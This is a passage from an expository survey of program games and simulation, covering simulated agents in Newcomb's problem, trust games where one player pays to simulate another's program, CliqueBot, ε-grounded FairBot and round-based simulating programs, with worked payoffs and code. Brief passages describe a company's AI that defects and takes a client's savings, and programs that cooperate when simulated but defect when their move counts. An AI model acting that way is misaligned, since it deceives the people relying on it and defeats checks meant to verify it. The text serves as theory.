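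With independent draws, a program can choose between the boxes at random and earn an average of $0.50. With shared draws, the simulation always takes the same box as the real run, so a program that takes a box always loses $1, and the best policy is to take neither. But a program that expects to take neither expects each box to contain $3 with probability 1/2, so paying $1 for one looks profitable. It will therefore take a box if it has any credence that it is the real run. Shared draws don't create this conflict in Newcomb's problem, because a simulated run gains from one-boxing whatever the real run does.

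### Choosing the output in every run at once

An agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's theory chooses an output that appears wherever its decision procedure runs, without asking which run it is. Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares defended a similar view in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Cooper and colleagues contrast this agent, which influences both the prediction and the real choice at once, with a possibly simulated agent, which influences only one of them. Some would call the influence on both causal, and others would call it only similar to causation.

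In the eight-line game, such an agent compares returning "one box" in both calls with returning "two boxes" in both. One-boxing earns $999,000 more. The agent doesn't need to assign a probability that it is being simulated, so it doesn't matter whether halfers or thirders are right. The result is also the same if the predictor reliably works out the program's output without running it.

The two approaches lead to different choices in the games that cause trouble for possibly simulated agents. If both runs use the same draws in the two-box game, an agent that chooses for both runs sees that taking a box always costs $1, so it takes neither. It also leaves the wine alone if it treats the predictor's forecast as depending on its policy. If a predictor simulates the agent three times and follows the majority, the agent doesn't get stuck on two-boxing, because it never considers changing one run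 while the others stay the same.

The two approaches can also give different recommendations when the players have different labels. Cooper and colleagues mention a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins with different-coloured shoes. A twin who looks down knows which one she is, so she can't reason that she may be the other, and CDT recommends defecting. The same could happen to two copies of a program that receive the names "player 1" and "player 2" as inputs. To keep CDT compatible with the optimal policy, Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give credence to being in situations that don't match what it observes. An agent that chooses its procedure's output doesn't need such credences, as long as the procedure treats both names alike.

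This approach differs from EDT. Its defenders often want a theory that one-boxes without treating every correlation as a reason to act. In Nozick's example of the son who may carry a deadly gene, changing the output of his decision procedure would not change whether he has the gene, so he can become an academic without regret.

Others try to justify one-boxing by placing the decision earlier in time. Neal attributes to Wolfgang Spohn the view that a player has in effect decided before the prediction, because later deliberation only reveals what they were already disposed to do. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a conclusion quite different from their earlier one. This objection is reasonable for people but weaker for a deterministic program, because any reconsidering is part of the code and the simulation runs it too.

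Theories in which the agent chooses its procedure's output have to explain what would happen if a deterministic program returned something it doesn't return. The agent in Drescher's problem lost money by answering such a question badly. A submitter avoids the question because one-boxing and two-boxing programs both exist, and the submitter can run the world function on each.

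## Deciding whether to pay to simulate another player

The predictors so far have had no payoffs of their own. In Newcomb's problem the predictor simulates every player because the rules require it, whatever the simulation costs. A predictor who is another player and must pay to run the program may sometimes prefer to guess, and the submitter can take advantage of that.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, define a simulation game for this situation. They take any two-player base game and give the first player one extra action, "simulate". A player who chooses it pays a cost c, learns which action the second player's program will take, and then plays a best response, meaning the reply that pays the simulator most. If the program's action is b, simulating is worth

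max over a of u₁(a, b) − c

where u₁(a, b) is the first player's payoff in the base game. The second player gets whatever the base game pays them for b and that reply.

The definition assumes that the simulation is always right and that the program can't react to being simulated. It also assumes that only one player can simulate, so two programs can't run each other forever. Because the simulator always plays a best response, it can't credibly threaten to punish the other player when doing so would lower its own payoff.

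### A trust game in which simulation costs 0.1

Alice can trust Bob or walk away, and Bob submits a program that cooperates or defects. Without simulation, Alice walks away, because Bob does better by defecting if there is any chance that she will trust him, and trusting a defector is worse for her than walking away. Both get 0, although each could have had 1. Letting Alice simulate Bob's program, which lowers her payoff by 0.1, gives the game below, with Alice's payoff first in each cell.

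| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 |

The last row follows from the best-response rule. After simulating, Alice trusts the program if it cooperates and walks away if it defects. Simulating lowers her payoff by 0.1 in both cases.

In any equilibrium with trust, both players have to randomise, and each one's probabilities must leave the other indifferent. Alice cannot always simulate while Bob always cooperates, because she could then save 0.1 by trusting him without simulating. If she were certain to do that, Bob would defect.

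Let q be the probability that Bob defects. Alice's expected payoffs are

Trusting: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Simulating: 0.9(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0.9 − q

These are equal when q = 0.1. Both are then worth 0.8, which is better than the 0 she gets by walking away.

Let s be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose she otherwise trusts Bob. Bob gets 1 if he cooperates, whether or not she simulates. If he defects, he gets 2 when she trusts him and 0 when she simulates, so his expected payoff from defecting is 2(1 − s). The two payoffs are equal when s = 1/2.

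In equilibrium, Bob defects 10% of the time, and Alice simulates him half the time and otherwise trusts him. Alice's expected payoff is 0.8 and Bob's is 1. On average, Alice gets 0.2 less than she would if she could rely on Bob. Simulation accounts for only 0.05 of that loss, and Bob's defections account for the other 0.15. When he defects, she gets −1 if she trusted him, and misses out on the gains from cooperation if she simulated him.

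The same calculation works for any cost c below 1/2. Bob defects with probability c, and Alice gets 1 − 2c. She simulates with probability 1/2 however small c is, because that probability has to keep Bob indifferent, and his payoffs don't depend on what she pays. At c = 0.01, she still simulates half the time, and Bob defects 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, as the simulation cost c changes, the simulator's equilibrium strategy stays the same and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of breakpoints where the equilibrium changes form. They also show that a player who simulates only some of the time must gain exactly c from the information. In the trust game, Alice gets 1 − q on average if she knows Bob's action in advance and 1 − 2q if she doesn't, so the information is worth q, and q must equal c.

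The paper's own example has larger stakes. Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. Cooperation earns each side $25,000, while an AI that defects takes all $150,000, her savings plus the profit. Hiring a programmer to simulate the AI costs $7,000. The company plays Bob's role and makes its AI defect with probability 7/100, the cost of simulation divided by the savings Alice could lose. Alice simulates with probability 5/6. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

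Simulation doesn't remove the old outcome, however. If Alice expects Bob to defect at least 90% of the time, she won't pay 0.1 to check, and if she always walks away, Bob has no reason to change. The trust game with simulation therefore has one equilibrium in which both players gain and others in which both still get 0. Which one they will reach can't be determined from the mathematics.

Economists had already found that a small price for looking can make a commitment worthless. A follower who is certain what a leader has done won't pay to observe it, so the leader has no reason to stick to the commitment. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard games, including models of two competing firms in which one moves first, a small observation cost leads to the same payoffs as an invisible first move. In their models, commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.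 In the trust game, commitment keeps some of its value even between fully rational players, but only in the equilibrium where both randomise.

A predictor that always simulates corresponds to a negative cost, because Alice would simulate every time if she were paid to, and Bob would then always cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues note that one can view Newcomb's problem as a variant of the trust game with simulation, but that writers on the problem usually fix the predictor's behaviour in advance. A submitter facing such a fixed predictor has no reason to ever submit a two-boxing program. When Alice has to pay to simulate, she sometimes skips the simulation, which gives Bob a reason to defect occasionally.

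### Which games become easier to solve

Solving a game here means finding its equilibria. In ordinary two-player games, even deciding whether some equilibrium gives the first player more than a given payoff is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

Many games become much easier to solve when the cost of simulation is low. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for games with generic payoffs, meaning that the result holds with probability 1 if all payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Such games have no tied payoffs. If the cost is positive but below the first breakpoint, then in every equilibrium either both players choose a single action or each mixes between exactly two. A computer can find all these equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

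In the trust game's equilibrium with trust, Alice mixes between simulating and her best reply to cooperation, and Bob mixes between cooperating and one tempting alternative. The trust game is not generic, because it has ties (walking away has a payoff of 0 whatever Bob does), but generic games can have equilibria of the same form. Only a few combinations of a reply, a main action and an alternative can form one in a generic game, so a computer can check them all quickly.

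Without the assumption about ties, simulation may not make equilibria easier to find. The proof embeds an arbitrary game G in a trust game. After a defection, the players play G instead of receiving fixed payoffs immediately. Finding the equilibria with simulation requires finding the equilibria of G, so the larger game is at least as hard to solve as G.

Deciding whether simulation helps in a given game is also hard. The paper proves that no fast general method can determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one, unless a large class of apparently hard problems can be solved quickly. Its discussion suggests that for generic payoffs one can quickly check whether simulation is beneficial. That seems optimistic, because the check requires comparing the equilibria with simulation to those of the original game, and the fast method finds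 only the former.

### When simulation helps both players

The trust game's good equilibrium is an instance of a general theorem. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if, when the second player can commit to an action before the first player responds, both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game. In the trust game, Bob would commit to cooperating and Alice would trust him, giving each of them 1 instead of 0.

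In every such game, if the cost is low enough, simulation adds an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to all the original ones. The theorem also requires that if the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, they all give the other player the same payoff. Otherwise the other player's incentives would depend on how the simulator breaks ties.

The theorem covers games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first player can't trust the second. In other games, simulation may benefit one player at the other's expense. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can never help the player whose program is simulated.

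More surprisingly, it can hurt the player who simulates, as in this game from the paper:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, so without simulation he plays left, she plays down, and she gets 2. If she always simulated, he would play right, because her best reply to right is up, which gives him 2 instead of 1. Alice would get only 1. She would be better off if she could refuse to play up, but the best-response rule doesn't allow that.

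The same harm can occur when simulation is voluntary and lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, Bob plays right 95% of the time, and Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays up. Her expected payoff is 0.95 and his is 2. The original equilibrium still exists, so whether the harm occurs depends on which equilibrium they play.

### A joint project with a password

Simulation can also make both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, Alice invites Bob to start a business with her. If he accepts, each of them earns 100, and he puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives her 200 and leaves Bob with −10. A wrong one sends her to prison, for a payoff of −999, while Bob gets 123. (The extra 23 comes with a citation to a paper on schadenfreude.)

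There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation Bob picks one at random, Alice doesn't guess, and each gets 100. If Alice can simulate Bob's choice, she learns the password and can steal the money, which earns her an extra 100 before the cost of simulating. Bob foresees this, so he turns down the project.

Bob can't refuse the offer every time, because Alice would then have no reason to pay for the simulation and he could safely accept. Suppose a refusal pays both players 0 and Alice must decide whether to simulate before she hears Bob's answer. If Bob accepts with probability a, simulating gains her 100a and costs her c, so she is indifferent between simulating and not simulating when a = c/100. Bob is indifferent between accepting and refusing when she simulates with probability 10/11. If c = 1, he accepts once in 100 games on average, her expected payoff falls from 100 to 1,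 and his falls from 100 to 0.

Both players in this example want simulation to be expensive, while in the trust game both have an equilibrium they like when it is cheap. Kovařík and colleagues combine the two ideas in a game where the best simulation cost is in between. If Alice trusts Bob, he chooses between the joint project and a number-guessing game that costs her 150 unless she can predict his number. Alice walks away if simulation is impossible, because she fears the guessing game, and Bob walks away if it is free, because he fears losing his money.

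If simulation costs 101, it is worth paying for in the guessing game, where it turns a loss of 150 into a gain of 150, but not in the joint project, where stealing gains only 100. Bob then nearly always chooses the project, but Alice still has to simulate about a quarter of the time to keep him from switching. Alice's expected payoff is roughly 100, and Bob's is roughly 75.

### When simulation reveals only the probabilities

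So far, simulating Bob's program has told Alice which action it will take. If the program draws on private randomness, she may learn only its probabilities, as with the rock, paper and scissors program described earlier. In their later paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues show that the gain in the trust game then disappears.

Suppose Bob submits a program that defects with probability d. If Alice simulates it and learns d, trusting the program is worth 1 − 2d to her, so she trusts it if d is at most 1/2. The paper assumes she breaks ties in Bob's favour. Without that assumption, he could set d just below 1/2. The table shows Bob's expected payoff from three programs.

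| Bob's program | Alice trusts blindly | Alice simulates and learns the move | Alice simulates and learns the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice simulates and sees Bob's actual move, she avoids every defection, so a program that defects half the time earns him only 0.5. If she sees only the probability of defection, she trusts the same program and is cheated half the time, so it earns him 1.5.

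The equilibrium with trust unravels in three steps:

1. A program that defects with some probability d below 1/2 earns Bob 1 + d whether Alice simulates or trusts him blindly. The program that defects half the time earns 1.5 in both cases, so Bob never submits the more cooperative one unless Alice is certain to walk away.
2. Against every program Bob might still submit, the best Alice can do after simulating is 0, from which she has to subtract the cost. She does better by walking away, so she never simulates.
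3. Without simulation, Bob defects if there is any chance that Alice will trust him. She therefore walks away, and both get 0.

Bob has no reason to leave Alice enough to cover the cost of simulating, which at c = 0.1 would mean defecting no more than 45% of the time. Once she has simulated, she can't get the 0.1 back, so any program that gives her a positive expected payoff is worth trusting. Both players would be better off if Bob could promise to stop at 45%.

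Unlike learning Bob's move, learning his program's probabilities tells Alice nothing new if she already knows which program he submitted. Every equilibrium of the base game therefore remains an equilibrium when simulation is available at a positive cost. The probabilities are useful to her only if Bob randomises over which program to submit, for example by usually submitting a reliable program but sometimes one that always defects.

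The same failure occurs in other games. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the second player sees the first player's action before choosing, learning the probabilities never adds an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to all the original ones. They assume that the second player never picks a reply when another would be better for both. The trust game fits this description because Bob's choice matters only after Alice has trusted him.

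The proof also begins with the second player holding down the first player's payoff. A player who can respond differently to each action can minimize the simulator's payoff after every action except one, which makes the remaining action attractive even if its payoff is very low. The simulator gets no more than they could have guaranteed themselves anyway, so they have no reason to pay for a simulation.

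### Where knowing the probabilities still helps

A designer probably has no fast way to determine which other games benefit from simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether learning the probabilities adds an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than every original one. The problem is still NP-hard if the goal is instead to improve one player's payoff, the total payoff, or the lower of the two payoffs. The researchers therefore look for specific kinds of games where simulation reliably helps.

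In the first kind, the simulator can trust the other player partially. Suppose that if Alice trusts Bob fully, they each get $20,000 if he cooperates, but he takes $100,000 from her if he defects. If she trusts him partially, they each get $10,000 if he cooperates, but he can take only $25,000 if he defects. Bob's program can't tell which kind of trust Alice has chosen.

Bob can no longer push Alice's payoff from full trust down to zero, because she would switch to partial trust before that. She is indifferent between the two when

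20(1 − d) − 100d = 10(1 − d) − 25d

where the payoffs are in thousands of dollars. The solution is d = 2/17, so Bob's best program under full trust cooperates about 88% of the time. Both kinds of trust are then worth about $5,900 to Alice, which leaves her something to spend on simulation.

If simulating costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits this program 92% of the time and a program that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates in about 31% of games, then fully trusts Bob if he submitted the first program and walks away if he submitted the second. In the remaining games she trusts him partially. On average she earns about $3,400 and he earns about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

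The general theorem requires a partial-trust option that gives the simulator a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Bob's payoff from cooperating under full trust must also be high enough that he doesn't prefer to cheat more often and receive only partial trust.

Simulation also helps in some games that combine trust with coordination. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob must first choose the same project out of two, and each project leads to a trust game. A player who stays out gets a payoff of 1. Once they have chosen the same project, Alice can walk away with 9 or 10, depending on the project, but Bob then loses 99. Even if Bob's program defects so often that Alice is indifferent between trusting him and walking away, she still gets far more than the 1 she would get by staying out.

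Without simulation, both players stay out. With it, there is an equilibrium in which Bob usually submits a program for the project Alice prefers but sometimes submits one for his own favorite, and Alice sometimes simulates it to find out which. The theorem requires that no single project is best for both and that Bob loses enough when Alice walks away. If their only problem were coordination rather than trust, simulation could help them avoid choosing different projects, but they could do just as well by agreeing on one.

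Privacy is the remaining case. In the joint project, Bob's program can draw its password at random while it runs. If Alice's simulation reveals only probabilities, she learns that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely, so she still can't steal the money. Kovařík and colleagues add such a password to the partial-trust game and let Bob stay out. If Alice can learn his program's actual moves, he stays out, and both do worse than if she had walked away. If she can learn only the probabilities, the partial-trust equilibrium still exists and both gain.

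A designer who records a program's random bits to make trust possible may therefore expose secrets the program needs to keep. The paper leaves open what happens when a simulator can do neither of these things exactly and instead estimates the program's behavior by running it several times with fresh random draws.

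## Writing two programs that simulate each other and still halt

So far, only one side has been able to run the other's program. If both players' programs can simulate each other, each may wait for the other's output and neither may ever halt. This problem arises in the two-player program game, where both players submit programs at the same time and each program receives the other's source code.

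### Program equilibrium

Write p(q) for the action that program p outputs when its opponent is program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, their payoffs are

u₁(p(q), q(p)) and u₂(p(q), q(p))

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoff functions of the base game. If the programs randomise, these are expected payoffs. The rules also have to cover programs that never halt. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, assumes either that every program is sure to halt or that one that doesn't counts as defecting.

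The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player can get more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. For player 1, this means that

u₁(p′(q), q(p′)) ≤ u₁(p(q), q(p))

for every program p′. The new program appears twice on the left. Replacing p with p′ can change player 1's own action, and it can also change what q does, because q reads the code of whatever it faces.

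For comparison, DefectBot always defects and CooperateBot always cooperates, whatever program they face. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, since nothing a player submits will make a DefectBot cooperate. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other, but better equilibria also become possible.

### CliqueBot

The program that McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all described is now usually called CliqueBot:

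```
def cliquebot(opponent, me):
    if opponent == me:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Both inputs are source code, and `me` is the program's own. When two CliqueBots meet, the texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, although they play only once and cannot punish each other later.

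Tennenholtz showed that the same trick works for many other outcomes. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they play their best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that a pair of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if some pair of independently randomised strategies produces it and each player gets at least their minimax payoff.

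The proof for two players starts with strategies s₁ and s₂ that produce the desired payoffs. Both players submit the same program. If the opponent's code matches its own, the program plays s₁ or s₂, depending on which player it represents. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that holds the opponent to their minimax payoff. A player who submits a different program therefore gets at most their minimax payoff, which is no more than they would have received by submitting the shared program.

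A player can submit a program that ignores the opponent's code and plays the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this guarantee equals the minimax payoff in a two-player game, so no equilibrium can give the player less.

The theorem permits lopsided outcomes, such as Oesterheld's example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first player accepts this because submitting any other program would trigger permanent defection and a payoff of 1. The first player would have no reason to switch programs as long as the second player's program cooperated at least one third of the time.

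### One extra space

If one player's copy of CliqueBot contains an extra space, the comparison fails in both programs, so both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. The same thing happens if one player writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

Such programs don't behave quite identically, as Filan notices in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. CliqueBot cooperates with one text and its reworded version cooperates with another, so they give different outputs when they face the same opponent.

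Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a program text. That is harder for people who write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, especially if the programs also do other things. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that cooperate more robustly, though they haven't agreed on a formal definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who visited a conference poster about this work found it strange that robustness had no definition of its own alongside Nash equilibrium.

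### Each program waits for the other

The most obvious robust program runs the opponent and copies its move:

```
def copycat(opponent, me):
    return run(opponent, me)
```

Here `run(opponent, me)` runs the opponent's program with `me` as the program it faces. An opponent's spacing and variable names no longer matter. Copycat cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, so if one player had to submit copycat first, the other player's best program would be one that cooperates.

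If both players submit copycat, the first copy runs the second, the second runs a new copy of the first, and so on forever. If the game has a step limit and counts a timeout as defection, both programs time out and each player gets 1.

Passing a counter to each simulation could stop the regress after a fixed number of levels, but the opponent's program could use the counter to detect whether it was in a simulation. A submitter could then write a program that cooperates in simulations and defects when its move counts. A program could beat the predictor in Newcomb's problem in the same way if its two runs received different inputs.

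### ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress at random instead:

```
def fairbot(opponent, me):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(opponent, me)
```

The function `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, so with probability ε, a small number such as 0.1, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it does what copycat does. The program is called ε-grounded FairBot, or FairBot for short.

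When two FairBots with the same ε meet, each call has probability ε of being the last. The chance of exactly n calls is (1 − ε)^(n−1) × ε, so the average number of calls is 1/ε. There is no upper limit, but at ε = 0.1 a run takes ten calls on average, and the chance of needing more than 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

The last call in the chain returns "cooperate". Each earlier call copies the answer it receives, so the program at the top also cooperates. The other player's program runs its own chain, probably of a different length, and cooperates too. Each player therefore gets 3 with certainty, even though the programs randomise.

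The two players don't need the same ε, and one of them can set it to zero. A copycat (ε = 0) and a FairBot cooperate because every second call in the chain of simulations is a FairBot, and one of those calls eventually ends the chain. FairBot also cooperates with rewritten versions of itself, and Oesterheld's later note proves that it cooperates with programs that search for proofs about their opponents, such as those in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It does not reach mutual cooperation with CliqueBot, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

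### How large ε can be

A submitter facing FairBot might hope to profit from its blind cooperation. Suppose they submit a program that defects against FairBot with probability d. FairBot defects only if it runs a simulation and sees a defection there, which has probability (1 − ε)d. The simulation uses its own random draws, so FairBot's move is independent of the opponent's actual move. The opponent's expected payoff is then

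3 + 2d − 3(1 − ε)d − (1 − ε)d²

or, after collecting terms,

3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d²

A program that always defects has d = 1 and gets 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε is greater than 1/2. But a program that defects only occasionally can get more than 3 whenever ε is greater than 1/3, because the d² term is negligible if d is small enough. If ε is 1/3 or less, neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so no value of d gives more than 3. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium if and only if ε is at most 1/3.

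| ε | Average number of calls | Payoff from always defecting | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | Best payoff against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 3.017 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.125 |

At ε = 0.4, the best program defects one time in six, but a designer who tested FairBot only against DefectBot would think this value was safe.

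Oesterheld's 2022 note uses a slightly different Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, and gives a limit of 2/3. The same calculation confirms this, since the opponent's payoff becomes 3 − (2 − 3ε)d, which exceeds 3 only if ε is above 2/3. In that game, occasional and constant defection become profitable at the same ε, because defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. With a temptation payoff of 5, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Rare defections nearly always meet cooperation, so they become profitable at a smaller ε than constant defection does.

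### Tit-for-tat without a second round

FairBot resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot's blind cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's first round, and its simulation corresponds to looking back one round.

The comparison is exact if the repeated game ends with probability ε after each round. A payoff in the next round then counts 1 − ε times as much as one now, so the discount factor is 1 − ε. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The weighted average is 5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, the same as DefectBot's payoff against FairBot.

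The stricter limit on ε also applies here. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 in the round where it defects. Tit-for-tat defects in the next round, so the player gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting once therefore raises the player's expected payoff if 2 is greater than 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε is above 1/3.

Oesterheld turned this resemblance into a general method for two-player games. The method converts any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program that plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and responds to the result. He proved that such programs inherit properties of the original strategies. For instance, tit-for-tat loses a little to a player who always defects because it cooperates in the first round, and FairBot loses a little to DefectBot because it cooperates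 with probability ε.

The method leaves out strategies that depend on more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. A program needs more than one simulation to imitate these strategies, because it has to find out several earlier moves or its own.

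### Why two simulations are too many

Suppose a program cooperates blindly with probability ε and otherwise runs two simulations, and each simulated program does the same. When ε is small, each call produces almost two new ones on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. The probability h that the whole tree eventually halts satisfies

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

because a call halts if it cooperates blindly or if both of its simulations halt. For ε below 1/2, the solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the program has only an 11% chance of ever finishing.

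The difficulty is worse with three or more players, because each program would naturally simulate all the others, but simulating just one is sometimes enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, describes a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, or keeps 2. Each program can simulate one randomly chosen opponent and copy its move. This is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting hurts all the other players equally.

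In another of the paper's games, that knowledge is essential. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 3 and the result is a defection, player 3 may have defected first or may be punishing player 2 for doing so. Fining the wrong player would reward the one who defected first. This problem remains however the program chooses whom to simulate, so the original kind of program can't sustain cooperation.

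### Choosing the round first

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is for the program to pick a round of an imaginary repeated game and then simulate everything that happened before it. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 in addition to the other programs' code:

```
def roundbot(programs, draws):
    T = 0
    while draws[T] >= epsilon:
        T = T + 1
    history = []
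    for t in range(1, T + 1):
        rest = draws[T + 1 - t:]
        history.append([run(p, rest) for p in programs])
    return policy(history)
```

The list `programs` includes the program's own code, and `run(p, rest)` runs p with the shortened list of draws. The program first counts how many draws come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program is in the first round and moves without simulating anyone.

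Suppose ε is 0.1 and the draws begin 0.8, 0.5, 0.03. Two draws come before the 0.03, so the program is in the third round. It first runs every program using the list of draws that starts at 0.03, which puts them in the first round. It then runs every program using the list that starts at 0.5, which puts them in the second. Once it has the moves from both rounds, it chooses its own.

Every simulation gets a shorter list, which corresponds to an earlier round, so the whole tree of simulations halts. A program can't detect that it is being simulated, because its list doesn't show how many draws the caller removed from the front. Since the program has the complete history of all players, it can follow any strategy for a repeated game, including grim trigger.

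### With shared draws

The results depend on whether all the programs receive the same list. If they do, for instance because a central party publishes the numbers, they are all in the same round and have the same history. If all the programs also use the same ε, each player's expected payoff equals their average payoff per round in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

This gives a folk theorem for programs that run each other without comparing code. For a small enough ε, an equilibrium exists for any payoffs the players could achieve with a shared random signal, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. This range is wider in one respect than Tennenholtz's, because his players randomise independently. For example, two players who both want a single prize can use the shared random numbers to decide who gets it.

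The paper illustrates the theorem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14, the others get nothing, and the rest of the gold falls into the sea. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

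With shared draws, the pirates can submit programs that cooperate until somebody defects and then all hire lawyers in every later round. Nobody can escape this punishment alone, because two lawyers are enough to impose it. A defector gains 4 in one round and loses 1 in each round after it. An average of (1 − ε)/ε rounds follow, so the expected loss is at least as large as the gain if ε is at most 1/5.

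A program that has shared draws can still use private ones too, and could then act differently in the real game than in the simulations. If a simulated program reads its private draws, the construction therefore replaces its move with a special mark, which other programs can treat as a defection. A program that needs a secret password, like Bob's in the joint project, would have to choose it with the shared draws. Oesterheld told Filan that the other programs could still protect the password by punishing anyone who used it to steal.

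The players must also agree beforehand on a shared source of random numbers and on how to read rounds from it, neither of which FairBot requires. If they use different values of ε, the programs still halt, since a draw eventually falls below even the smallest ε, but the programs no longer correspond to players in a single repeated game. If they use different sources, each program simulates a different history, as it would with private draws.

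### Without shared draws

When each program has only its own list of draws, one pirate's simulations may show a defection while another's show everyone cooperating. The first pirate is then the only one to hire a lawyer, which achieves nothing.

Pirate 1 can exploit this by submitting a program that defects if the draw immediately after the first one below ε is less than 3/4. That draw is the same in every round another pirate simulates, because shortening the list removes numbers only from the front. A pirate's simulations therefore show her defecting in every round or in none, so looking further back doesn't help. Each of the other two catches her with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of whether she actually defects.

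If both hire a lawyer whenever they catch her, the chance that two lawyers appear is 9/16. She then gets 9. Otherwise, she gets 14 if she actually defects and 10 if she doesn't, which is 13 on average. Her expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

If the others defect instead of hiring lawyers, she still gets about 10.66. Both payoffs are better than the 10 she gets by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

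The paper proves that, without shared draws, no set of programs that use one another's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation in the pirates' game. The proof assumes that no program is written to loop forever if it detects a defection. It also limits which made-up opponents a program may use in its simulations. Otherwise, a program could run its opponent against a CliqueBot, and the result would reveal information about the opponent's text.

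Private draws are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. A punishment then has the same effect whether or not somebody else punishes at the same time, so the punishers don't need to coordinate. In such games, the players can reach any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as everyone gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. One such game is the one in which player 1 can move money between the other two. A defector in that game gains 5 but can lose 3 to player 1 and another 3 when the remaining player stops cooperating, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

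Even two players can be worse off without shared draws. In one of the paper's trust games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability q. If ε is tiny, player 1's program sees greed in its simulations about as often, so it sends the money with probability 1 − q. Player 2's expected payoff is

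(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²

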